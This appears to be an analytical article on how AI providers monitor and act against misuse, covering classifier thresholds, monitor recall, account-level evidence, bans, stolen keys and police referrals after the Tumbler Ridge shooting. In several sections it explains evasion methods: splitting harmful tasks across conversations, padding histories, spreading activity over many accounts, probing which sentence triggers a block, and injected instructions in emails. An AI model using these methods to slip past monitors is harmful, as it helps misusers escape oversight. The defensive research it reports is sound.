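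Nobody knows which of these figures is right. The expected harm from a miss is the damage an attack would do, multiplied by the probability that the model's help brings it about. AI providers can't estimate either number from a long record of past cases, as banks can with fraud, and they can't average out a pandemic over a million transactions. A provider therefore can't use the rule to decide where to set the threshold for catastrophic misuse, but can use it to work out what a chosen threshold assumes. For example, anyone who flags only above 1% is treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false flag.

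Missing one harmful request may also matter less than the worst case suggests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) argues that a serious cyberattack needs dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker has to get past the safeguards repeatedly. If a screen missed each harmful request 20% of the time, independently, the chance of missing ten in a row would be about 1 in 10 million. A universal jailbreak works across many requests, so the misses would no longer be independent. This is why OpenAI concentrates on blocking such jailbreaks.

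A provider can also reduce the harm done by a false flag, which is easier to measure. OpenAI says that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models, and that they can obstruct innocent users. In ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, those users can retry the request on a less capable model. A provider can reasonably set a lower threshold when mistakes are easier to correct.

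The threshold need not be the same for everyone. OpenAI can switch on a stricter setting for risky accounts, and base rates are one reason to do so. If 1 in 100 conversations from such accounts were malicious, instead of 1 in 100,000, about 95% of the first-stage flags in the earlier example would be correct. But the stricter cybersecurity setting also refuses most of the dual-use work that the standard policy allows, so an honest security researcher whose account is wrongly judged risky loses help with most of that work. Even a single threshold can produce more false flags for some groups than for others.

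### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI's monitor first uses fast classifiers to screen material by topic, then uses a slower reasoning model to judge how harmful the answer is. In the version OpenAI released with GPT-5.6 in July 2026, a flag from any one of the classifiers sends material to the reasoning model, a rule that favours recall over precision.

For users outside the trusted access programmes, the second tier also blocks help with some dual-use tasks, such as chaining several exploits or troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus. OpenAI considers intent later, when it reviews accounts.

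The first tier screens for topics rather than malice, so most of the conversations it passes on are innocent. Suppose it sent 1% of the 10 million conversations in the earlier example to the second tier, including 95 of the malicious ones. If the second tier again kept 90% of the malicious conversations and 2% of the innocent ones, it would produce about 2,000 false flags, with a precision of about 4%. A monitor built this way therefore needs a much more discriminating second tier than the arithmetic for two malice detectors suggests.

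OpenAI published the monitor's recall on a test set for each field, with separate figures for checks on the user's prompt and on the model's response.

| | Overall | Prompt | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 94.8% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 80.6% | 74.9% | 79.8% |

These figures suggest that the two checks often miss the same cases. If their errors were independent, the two checks together would miss only about 1% of the biology cases and 5% of the cybersecurity cases, assuming that all three columns cover the same examples and that a flag from either check counts as a catch. The monitor actually missed about 5% and 19%. In cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the response raised recall by less than one percentage point.

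None of these percentages is a rate on live traffic, because OpenAI built the test set from deliberately hard cases. Ordinary misuse may be easier to spot, which would make live recall higher. But recall could also be lower, because the real examples come only from misuse that OpenAI noticed or suspected and so leave out attackers who escaped suspicion.

OpenAI's table also gives no false positive rate, so nobody can calculate the monitor's precision from it, even if they guess the base rate. Some other safeguards have such a figure. For example, Anthropic has published how often its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen prompts and answers, refuse ordinary traffic.

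Random samples of real conversations would reflect live performance more closely, but rare misuse is hard to count that way. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write the final reply, and used an automated grader to look for violations. It estimated that 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy, but cautioned that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless replies would produce about ten false violations per 100,000, which is more than the 8.6 OpenAI estimated in total.

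OpenAI kept the two-tier design for GPT-6 Astra in September, and again describes the reasoning tier as about as good as GPT-5.5's. The newest outside evidence is SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, which covers versions of GPT-6 Astra's successor with and without the surrounding classifiers. An early version without the classifiers rarely refused a set of requests for help with evading biological screening, whereas GPT-6 Astra had refused more readily under similar conditions. Every version with the full safeguards refused all of these requests. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated model that refused them all even without the classifiers. Testing only the complete system would have missed the fault in the model's own refusals.

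## Judging a message, a conversation, an account or a group of accounts

The calculations above treat each conversation as one case. A provider can also judge a single message, everything an account has done, or a group of accounts that seem to belong to the same operator. A larger unit gives the provider more evidence, but that evidence takes longer to collect, and an innocent user can lose much more than one answer if the provider makes a mistake.

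| Unit | Evidence available | When the provider can act | How an opponent gets past it | Who suffers from a false flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | One request and its answer | Before the user receives the answer | Reword the request, or ask for a harmless-looking part of it | A user who loses one answer |
| Conversation | Earlier requests and answers | Partway through the task | Start a new conversation, or pad this one with innocent requests | A user who loses a piece of work |
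| Account | Past conversations, payment details, devices and habits | After enough activity has built up | Open or steal another account | The account holder and anyone who shares the account |
| Group of accounts | Whatever the accounts have in common, such as a device, a payment card or their timing | After linking the accounts | Keep the accounts' devices, cards and habits separate | Strangers who happen to share a network or a device |

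Only a check on the message or the conversation can stop the first harmful answer. An account's history helps most against someone who needs many answers, such as an attacker whose operation takes hundreds of exchanges with the model. Providers usually combine these levels of checking, since flagged messages make up much of the evidence about an account.

### How Facebook came to score more than messages

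Email providers began to weigh a sender's reputation when spammers learned to disguise their words, and banks compare each payment with the cardholder's habits. Facebook's defences developed similarly. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes a system that was checking 25 billion user actions a day by March 2011.

One of Facebook's targets was phishing messages, which attackers sent from stolen accounts to the owners' friends, with links to fake login pages. The earliest had predictable subject lines, so Facebook could catch them by their wording and volume. The attackers then added stray punctuation and images, and varied the channels they used. In response, Facebook also checked recipients' spam reports and the internet address each message came from. To get past the address check, attackers had to send messages through proxies or networks of hijacked computers,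 which is harder than rewriting a sentence. Stein and colleagues recommend choosing signals partly by how hard they are for an attacker to change, whereas in most machine learning they are chosen only by how much they improve accuracy.

A sample rule in the paper combines evidence about the account and the message. It moves a message to the spam folder if the message contains a link, the sender scores above 0.41 on a classifier for fake accounts, and the link scores above 0.74 on a classifier for bad links. Under this rule, a suspected fake account can still send messages without links, and a well-established user can share a suspicious link.

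Facebook also counted events across accounts, because attackers were opening parallel fake accounts to get around per-account limits. Its fastest counters, which updated within 15 milliseconds, could track how often a link had appeared in the past hour. Another process updated its data on each link and internet address within ten seconds. A daily process counted how many different users had posted each link. If 500 accounts each posted the same link once, that daily count would look unusual even though no single account did.

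Even so, attacks could grow for hours. Facebook detected one phishing campaign in its eighth hour, after the attacker had used a small set of stolen accounts to steal many more. Stein and colleagues therefore put speed ahead of accuracy. They would rather have a 2% false positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than 1% tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. They don't report recall or precision for the system, so the paper is better evidence of how such teams work than of how well they do. According to *Deep Entity Classification*, a later Facebook paper, finding abusive accounts is difficult because the classifier needs signals that attackers can't easily manipulate and enough labelled accounts to learn from, and it has to score every active account, potentially billions.

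These methods should carry over best to AI misuse that involves repetition, such as running scams or propaganda through many accounts. They are less suited to finding one person with one dangerous project. A phisher has to send a link to many people, some of whom will report it, but someone who asks a model for help with a weapon contacts no victims. If that person opens a second account, its text may have nothing in common with the first.

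### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose a classifier fires on 6% of the messages that malicious users send and on 2% of everyone else's. A single firing means little, but the provider can combine many messages by working with odds, the probability that a user is malicious divided by the probability that they are not. Each firing multiplies the odds by 0.06/0.02, or 3. Each message without a firing multiplies them by 0.94/0.98, or about 0.96. For a user with k firings in n messages,

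odds afterwards = odds before × 3ᵏ × (0.94/0.98)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Six firings in 50 messages multiply the odds that a user is malicious by about 116. If 1 user in 10,000 is malicious, this raises the probability to only about 1%. In a population of a million users who each send 50 messages, about 5 malicious users and 418 innocent ones would have exactly six firings. If the provider banned them all, about 99% of the banned users would be innocent. But the provider now has a few hundred accounts to examine closely instead of a million.

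A malicious user also averages only three firings in 50 messages, not six, and three firings multiply the odds of malice by less than 4. At that average rate, it would take roughly 340 messages for malice to become as likely as innocence.

An opponent can prevent this build-up by using several accounts. Suppose the same 50 messages come from five accounts, ten from each, with one flag on each of four accounts and two on the fifth. The odds of malice rise by a factor of about 2 for each of the four accounts and about 6 for the fifth, so even the fifth account's probability of malice is below 0.1%. Multiplying the five unrounded factors gives 116 again, so a provider that correctly links the accounts recovers all the evidence. If it links accounts wrongly, for example because five students share a university network, it combines flags from unrelated people.

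Padding also works, because about 115 extra messages that don't set off the classifier would cancel out the six firings. A provider that ignored such messages and flagged anyone with six firings would avoid this problem, but it would also flag a typical innocent user after about 300 messages.

The formula is accurate only if all innocent users set off the classifier equally often, which is unlikely. Suppose 1% of them do security work that sets it off on 6% of their messages, the same rate as for attackers. In a population of a million, there would be about 10,000 such people and 100 malicious users. The classifier's flags alone could then never raise the probability that a user is malicious above about 1%, however many messages the provider collected. To tell the two groups apart, the provider would need another kind of evidence, such as who the user is or whose systems they are testing.

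### Tasks split into harmless-looking parts

A user who expects a refusal can break a task into parts that each have an ordinary use, ask about them separately and combine the answers elsewhere. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, give the example of someone who wants to sell fake concert tickets and might ask about the security features of tickets, printing images at home, photographs for online listings and resale sites. A concertgoer or an honest seller could ask any of these questions. Liao and colleagues had a model split 600 harmful goals into five questions each. Eight other models fully refused only about 3% of the questions and partly refused another 7%.

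Real cases can look just as ordinary. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites news reports about a man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Flagging everyone who asked similar questions would probably catch mostly hunters and people buying fireworks.

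Brown and colleagues tested how much splitting helps. They wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that well-guarded models tended to refuse and small, unguarded models tended to get wrong. A small model split each question into parts, asked a stronger model those parts and worked out an answer from the replies. With GPT-5 as the stronger model, this method got 45% of the questions right, compared with about 1% when the researchers asked GPT-5 directly. Training the small model to split questions better raised the score to 51%. Some of the correct answers were guesses, since the questions were multiple choice.

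The researchers then tried to detect the split questions. They measured each detector by AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. A standard safety classifier that judged prompts one at a time reached only 0.60 on the split questions, compared with 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89.

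Next, Brown and colleagues judged users instead of prompts. A detector that reads only a user's latest prompts is easy to defeat, because innocent prompts soon push the harmful ones out. They instead kept the 30 most suspicious prompts from up to 400 in each user's history and had a model read them together, much as Graham's spam filter resisted padding by considering only the fifteen most informative words. The change raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 with the small trained classifier, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger general-purpose model. More context therefore helped mainly when the model could relate the prompts to one another.

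Padding still caused many more false positives. One likely reason is that almost anyone who asks hundreds of technical questions will have 30 that look suspicious out of context. The test was harder than screening ordinary traffic in one respect, because the simulated innocent users also asked about sensitive biology. But the researchers assumed that each attacker had only one account.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) studies a different setting, in which the model is an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. The benchmark contains about 6,200 synthetic transcripts and tests 17 monitor configurations. It includes 582 harmful tasks, each split into three to thirteen requests, and a similar number of harmless tasks.

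Earlier tests mostly measured whether a monitor flagged a harmful transcript at all. Pramod and colleagues also measured whether its first flag came at a useful time, between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. In one transcript, this period begins when the agent decides to send an email designed to steal passwords and ends when it forwards the stolen data. The table shows results for split tasks with one model, Gemma 4, as the monitor and a false positive rate of at most 10%.

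| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's latest message | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, judging its overall intent | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Selected quotations from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Reading the whole conversation improved recall, but most of the badly timed flags came too early. Many fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag may be useful if it only triggers a closer look, but it would give a provider weak grounds for ending a customer's work. The timing figures also somewhat overstate the monitors' performance, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each monitor afterwards. When they fixed the threshold in advance on separate transcripts,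 the share of well-timed flags fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

The results look better than those of Brown and colleagues, even for the monitor that reads one message at a time. This may be because an agent's actions reveal more than a user's questions do. A false positive rate of 10% is still far too high for routine use because misuse is so rare. Pramod and colleagues also caution that they used a fixed set of transcripts, all completed by a single model, so the results don't show how well the monitors would detect someone trying to avoid them.

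The right label depends on what the screen is for. In another of their tests, the researchers altered harmful transcripts so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts. The researchers count these flags as errors because the agent did nothing harmful. In a screen for intent, many of them might reasonably count as correct, since the user had still tried to get harmful help.

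The malicious party may also be someone other than the user. In some of the transcripts, the harmful instruction was hidden in material the agent read, such as an email. On these, the monitor that judged the conversation's overall intent did little better than chance (AUC 0.52), while the version that judged the agent's latest action reached 0.985. A provider that held the account responsible for every harmful action would penalize the victim of such an attack.

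In August 2026, Liao and colleagues described a defence against harmful tasks that users split across separate conversations. A small search model first looks through a store of past queries for ones that may serve the same hidden goal as the new query. A second model then checks whether the new query and those results together suggest a harmful task. Ordinary search tools look for similar wording or topics, so the researchers trained the search model to find questions that look different but belong to the same task.

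An eight-billion-parameter Llama model recognized 50% of the queries that belonged to harmful tasks when it read one past query found by a search, and 77% when it read five. With five, 91% of the queries it flagged did belong to harmful tasks. When the researchers instead gave it five queries that they knew came from the same task, it recognized only about one percentage point more. Most of the remaining misses therefore came from the model misclassifying queries, not from the search. The 91% was measured on the researchers' test set and would be much lower in traffic where harmful tasks are rare.

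The search did less well among similar questions. Liao and colleagues hid the parts of each task among 50,000 real user queries. For 96% of the test queries, the top result was another part of the same task. This fell to 77% after they added, for each test query, five similar-looking queries with a different purpose. In the hardest version of the test, the five search models they compared succeeded on only 51% to 62% of the harmful queries. A provider would store far more than 50,000 queries, including many from students and professionals asking about the same subjects. The researchers acknowledge that combining unrelated questions could make an innocent user look dangerous, and they present the method as a way to choose cases for review, not as a complete defence.

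### OpenAI's use of account-level and request-level checks

OpenAI faced the problems of judging accounts when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks and described its safeguards as a precaution.

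OpenAI used classifiers to detect signs of suspicious cyber activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model less capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page warned that rerouting could affect developers and security professionals doing legitimate work, and even people whose work had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Affected accounts could regain the stronger model by joining the trusted access programme. OpenAI expected rerouting to affect a very small portion of traffic.

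At first, only a test version of OpenAI's command-line tool for Codex told users when a weaker model was answering. OpenAI promised to add the notice to the other versions of Codex within days. A developer without the notice might have blamed the stronger model for the worse answers, and would have had little reason to report a false positive. Customers who used the model through the API, the interface for other software, could temporarily lose access altogether. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user complained that this applied even to organisations whose identity OpenAI had already verified.

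OpenAI acknowledged that trusted access would not suit everyone, and said it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks "in most cases". A mistaken check on one request disrupts a developer's work less than losing access to the model entirely. But a provider that judged each request on its own would lose the accumulated evidence it needs to recognize a task split across several requests.

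The system that OpenAI described in July combines a real-time monitor, which blocks individual responses, with account history. According to the company's help page, whether a user meets extra safety checks can depend on "recent activity on your account" as well as on the request. Some versions of OpenAI's products still showed an older notice that the user's conversations had "multiple flags".

The July system card for GPT-5.6 also explains what can count against an account once its risk score is high enough for review. Repeated attempts to search for software weaknesses on a large scale can count, as can repeated requests for practical help with biology that the policy forbids. OpenAI may also act against dual-use work if it finds signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation towards harm. The thresholds vary between products.

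OpenAI calls this kind of enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts that it may flag valuable defensive work, which it gives as the reason for expanding trusted access. It does not report how often its account reviews are wrong.

In September, OpenAI used the same words in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, but it also relied on account history in new ways. Its monitoring systems now use more context for accounts it considers high-risk, which also face the stricter refusals described earlier. In assessing cyber threats, OpenAI assumes that users may combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. A separate safeguard combines signs of self-harm or violence from different conversations.

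### When an account is not one person

A history is most useful when one person has produced all of it. But many businesses build products on a provider's API, so thousands of people may reach the model through one account. Suppose an app has 1,000 users who each send 50 messages. The classifier from the earlier example would fire about 1,000 times even if every user were innocent, and chance alone would often move that number up or down by 30. One malicious user who set it off six times instead of once would make no noticeable difference. If the provider discovered the misuse some other way and closed the account, it would also cut off the other 999 users.

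OpenAI offers businesses a safety identifier, a field in which they can mark each request with a code for the person who sent it. OpenAI can then examine one person's history and restrict that person without shutting down the whole app. But the field is optional, and the codes are only as reliable as the business that assigns them. A careless business could let a banned user return under a new code, and a dishonest one could give every request a different code.

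Some requests also arrive with nothing to connect them to earlier ones. OpenAI describes this problem for another monitor, which checks whether Astra is exceeding its user's instructions. The monitor can check each of these requests separately, but it can't combine them into a full record of the agent's work or automatically pause the conversation. A screen for malicious users would have the same trouble reconstructing a task split across such requests, unless it could connect them through the account.

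Privacy agreements also limit what a provider can review. Under zero data retention, a provider agrees not to store a customer's prompts and answers after processing them. OpenAI's developer documentation has a separate section on enforcement for organisations without this arrangement. A provider could still run real-time checks under zero data retention, since it has to process the text anyway. But without stored text, it could not recheck last month's requests after discovering a new kind of misuse, keep a user's 30 most suspicious prompts, or search past conversations for the other parts of a task. If the agreement allowed it, the provider could keep a running risk score without the text. A customer who disputed that score would then have no record to point to, and a reviewer could not check whether the original flags were right.

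## Acting on a flag, and users who return under new accounts

The table lists the ways a provider can respond to a flagged request or account, roughly from mildest to most severe. A provider can use several at once.

| Response | Cost to an innocent user | What it reveals to an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Log the flag | Some privacy, and a record that may count against them later | Nothing |
| Run extra checks | A delay, and perhaps a stranger reading the conversation | Little, unless answers become noticeably slower |
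| Answer more cautiously | Less help with legitimate work near the forbidden subject | That this wording fails, if the difference shows |
| Switch to a weaker model | Worse answers, even to unrelated questions | Little if the switch is silent |
| Demand proof of identity | Time and personal documents, or exclusion for lack of them | That the account is under suspicion |
| Suspend the account | Interrupted work | That something recent crossed a line |
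| Ban the account | Lost work, history and paid services | That the next account has to behave differently |
| Tell the police | A police visit, an arrest or detention | Nothing until the police act |

Logging requires the provider to keep information that some customers pay to keep private, though it seems to have almost no other drawbacks. OpenAI has previewed a system, Private Safety Processing, for customers with zero data retention. The text stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or in storage encrypted with the customer's own keys. OpenAI's software analyses the text, discards its copy and keeps only narrowly defined signs of abuse, without giving staff access to the text. A customer who kept the text could use it to dispute a flag.

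A provider that suspects a user can make the model's answers more cautious instead of closing the account. OpenAI, for example, can switch on stricter refusals for GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the first OpenAI model to reach the level of cyber capability the company calls Critical. A wrongly flagged user keeps the account and can still get help with other work. But if the provider doesn't tell users about the setting, an honest security researcher may conclude that the model is bad at the job. The argument for keeping it secret is that an attacker might draw the same wrong conclusion.

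The least revealing responses are therefore the hardest to appeal. Some Codex users had this problem in February 2026, when OpenAI rerouted their requests to a weaker model before all its products could display a notice.

### Extra authentication and delayed bans

A bank's one-time passcode delays an honest customer by a few seconds. It is useful because the bank mainly wants to know whether the person paying is the account holder. An AI provider can use the same check when it suspects that someone has stolen an account. The check doesn't stop someone who uses their own account to plan an attack, because they have the right phone and will pass.

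Delaying a ban serves a different purpose, which is to hide what triggered it. Suppose one of 1,000 sentences in a long prompt causes an immediate block. An opponent can find that sentence in ten tests by repeatedly splitting the remaining sentences in half and keeping whichever half the screen blocks. If the provider instead answers as usual and closes the account a week later, the opponent knows only that something in that week's activity looked suspicious.

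Harm continues while a provider delays a ban, so delay suits misuse that does only a little damage with each answer, such as writing spam. The provider can use the time to find the spammer's other accounts and close them all together. It can't justify waiting when a single answer might help someone build a weapon, but it can withhold that answer at once and delay only the ban.

### The price of a new account

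Social media provides the best measurements of how easily banned users can return. For the 2013 paper *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Kurt Thomas and colleagues spent ten months buying more than 120,000 Twitter accounts from 27 bulk merchants, typically for a few cents each. They then used patterns in how the merchants registered accounts to identify several million more, and Twitter disabled 95% of them. During the months they were active, the 27 merchants had registered 10% to 20% of all the accounts that Twitter later flagged for spam.

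Immediately after the mass ban, the researchers placed new orders with the merchants, and Twitter had already suspended about nine in ten of the accounts they received. Two weeks later, the share had fallen to about half. The merchants were adapting, and Twitter would have had to keep updating its detection to stay as effective.

Many websites now require a phone number, but merchants sell phone verification too. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, a project at the University of Cambridge, tracks the price of passing text-message verification for fake accounts on more than 500 platforms. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in Britain and $0.26 in the United States, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. A phone check therefore adds very little to the cost of returning under a new account in some countries and much more in others.

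What matters to the offender is how much use they get from each account:

added cost per useful answer = c / n

If a replacement account costs c and provides n useful answers before the provider closes it, the account adds c/n to the cost of each answer. Suppose an account costs $0.10 and lasts for 20 useful answers, which adds half a cent to each. If the provider also requires a $20 subscription, the added cost rises to about $1 per answer. If it then detects the misuse after two useful answers, the added cost is about $10. Faster detection and more expensive accounts therefore reinforce each other, whereas delaying a ban gives the offender more answers for the same money.

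A spammer who earns a cent from each message can afford a new account at half a cent but not at a dollar. Someone who wants help with one attack would barely notice paying $10 for one, and an intelligence service could pay thousands. Bans are therefore most effective against repetitive misuse that earns little each time, and least effective against the rare user the provider most wants to stop.

A wrongly banned professional may lose far more than a spammer who treats accounts as disposable. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that when the company bans someone, it may also close that user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, though the user can appeal. A ban has little force without these measures, but they make a false positive more serious.

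Ban counts are also a poor measure of how many people a provider has stopped. If offenders return repeatedly, the millions of accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 belonged to far fewer people.

### Stolen keys and networks of accounts

A thief who steals a customer's access gets a new identity for free, along with the customer's good record. In September 2026, Anthropic described a case involving criminals thought to belong to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding payment not to leak it. The criminals took their targets' AI API keys during several break-ins and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In that time they broke into a French retail chain, continued an attack on a non-profit and worked on a shop for stolen payment cards.

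If a provider bans an account because its key was stolen and misused, it cuts off the victim. Cancelling the stolen key and issuing a new one to its owner would stop that thief without ending the owner's service. To choose correctly, the provider has to notice that the account's behaviour has changed, much as a bank notices unusual spending on a card. This is harder when many programs and employees share a key, since their normal use may already be varied.

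Distillation, the practice of training one AI model on another's answers, gives companies a reason to run thousands of accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. One reseller of access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with its other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

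Safeguards that rely on refusals catch little distillation traffic, because a question about programming or logic is harmless in itself. In Anthropic's September report, the only misuse involving its more heavily protected Fable and Mythos models was a distillation case. The evidence is mainly in what the accounts have in common, so if a provider bans them one at a time, the operator will mostly just learn how long an account lasts.

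Banned users may also turn to a competitor. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably from Russia, that returned after a ban. It used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed meant for other companies' video generators. OpenAI could close the accounts again, but it had no control over the other models.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to report her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report her. Eight months later, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained in a letter to Canada's minister of artificial intelligence that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026).

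The decision seems to have divided OpenAI's staff. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, states that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and that some wanted to contact the police. British Columbia's government has since sued OpenAI. It alleges that the review team recommended a referral and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested that allegation.

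On 10 February 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account, and OpenAI's system for recognizing banned users who return did not detect it. The company discovered the account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. O'Leary promised better detection of returning users but did not explain how the system had missed this one.

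By the time of the letter, OpenAI had already relaxed its referral criteria. After consulting experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement several months earlier, it decided that a case could qualify even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. The letter doesn't mention reviewing other accounts banned under the old criteria. A provider that lowers its threshold can apply the new one to past cases if it still has the records.

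Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town in the spring that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. OpenAI later asked a California court to dismiss dozens of claims by victims and their families, arguing that the cases belonged in British Columbia. It also tried to keep the shooter's conversations sealed. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a judge rejected most of that request on 3 December. She allowed narrow redactions, including of advice about weapons and explosives.

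The court released the newly unredacted complaints on 8 December. According to the complaints, as Johnson reports in *‘Barbie with a body count’* (2026), the user told ChatGPT in spring 2025 that she thought about a mass-casualty attack and enjoyed the idea. In other exchanges she mentioned having access to firearms, asked whether she should carry out a shooting at a particular shopping mall, and later wrote that she was going to do it. ChatGPT replied that it was taking her seriously but would not call the police. Johnson does not date the exchange about the mall, so it is unclear whether reviewers had it in June. Six months before the shooting, she asked how people online would see her after an attack. That was after the ban, so she presumably used the second account.

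### How readily to tell the police

The strongest argument for a lower threshold is that a provider and the police know different things. OpenAI had the shooter's conversations. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that the police had dealt with her several times and had apprehended her more than once under mental health law. Evidence that looked inconclusive to OpenAI might have looked more urgent to an officer who knew her history. A referral also concerns the person, who can replace a banned account.

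British Columbia's lawsuit claims that a single phone call could have prevented the killings. That is possible, but the police already had reasons for concern and had not been able to prevent them. We also can't tell from this case how many other users wrote similar things and never hurt anyone.

That number matters because of base rates. In a hypothetical example, a service has 500 million users, and 1 in 100,000 of them writes something comparably alarming in a year. If the provider referred all 5,000 and ten were planning an attack, 4,990 of the referrals would be for people who were not. Some of those people would still need help, but a visit from armed officers could frighten or endanger them. Others might stop discussing violent thoughts with anyone.

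OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It says they are helping to disrupt violent plots, but Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for an earlier quarter and did not say how many referrals had led to arrests or charges. Nobody outside the company can tell from the total whether the threshold for referral is too high or too low. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including the missing figures.

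In one of the cases that OpenAI cited in support, a farmer in Brazil allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The authorities there held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. If the allegation is true, the referral may have saved the boy's life. The farmer's lawyer denies the allegation and argues that OpenAI supplied only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Investigators need both sides of a conversation to judge whether someone was stating a plan or, for example, continuing a story.

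Futurism, an online magazine, raised two practical objections after OpenAI announced that it might refer users to the police. The company has to work out where a user is before it can send help. Someone could also pose as another person and type threats to get armed police sent to that person's home, a form of harassment called swatting. Cheap and stolen accounts make swatting easier.

Companies also differ in how certain they want to be before acting on a flag. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) found that Anthropic had made at least nine police reports during the year about threats to its staff and offices, five of them about threats in conversations with Claude. Anthropic gave the police identifying information about those five reports' users, even where its security staff doubted that the threat was credible. Anthropic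 was judging threats against itself, though an employer has good reason to be cautious about its employees' safety.

The privacy objection to a referral is that the company alone decides what the police may learn. When a government asks for a user's data, a policy from OpenAI (2025) requires valid legal process or a good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. A referral starts with the company's own suspicion, which no judge has reviewed. American law may also protect these conversations less than users expect. In the dispute over the shooter's records, the judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which limits the disclosure of electronic communications, applied to ChatGPT.

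Milder interventions need less certainty. OpenAI can already notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if its reviewers see signs of acute distress. In April it said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact. In the autumn it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which a user seems fixated on violence. It may also pause an account after several such chats (Reuters, *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push*, 2026). A pause gives reviewers time to read the case, but the user can open another account in the meantime.

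### Verifying legitimate users instead

Trusted access reverses the usual procedure by having legitimate users come forward before anything has made them look suspicious. OpenAI now calls its trusted access programme for cybersecurity Daybreak Access and offers it in two tiers, Blue and Red.

An individual applicant needs a paid plan, an identity check and stronger account security, including at least one physical security key. OpenAI gave existing individual members until 1 October 2026 to meet the security requirements. It rejects anyone whose identity check shows they are under 18. The programme is not available in every region. Organisations apply through a separate process.

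The physical key holds a secret that nobody can copy to another device. Chip cards defeated counterfeiters in much the same way. OpenAI also checks signed information from the key about which model of key it is, and does not accept a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager. A thief who learns the user's password still can't sign in without one of the user's keys or recovery codes. API keys remain easy to copy, so for its specialized GPT-6 Cyber model OpenAI also requires the customer's requests to come from an approved internet address.

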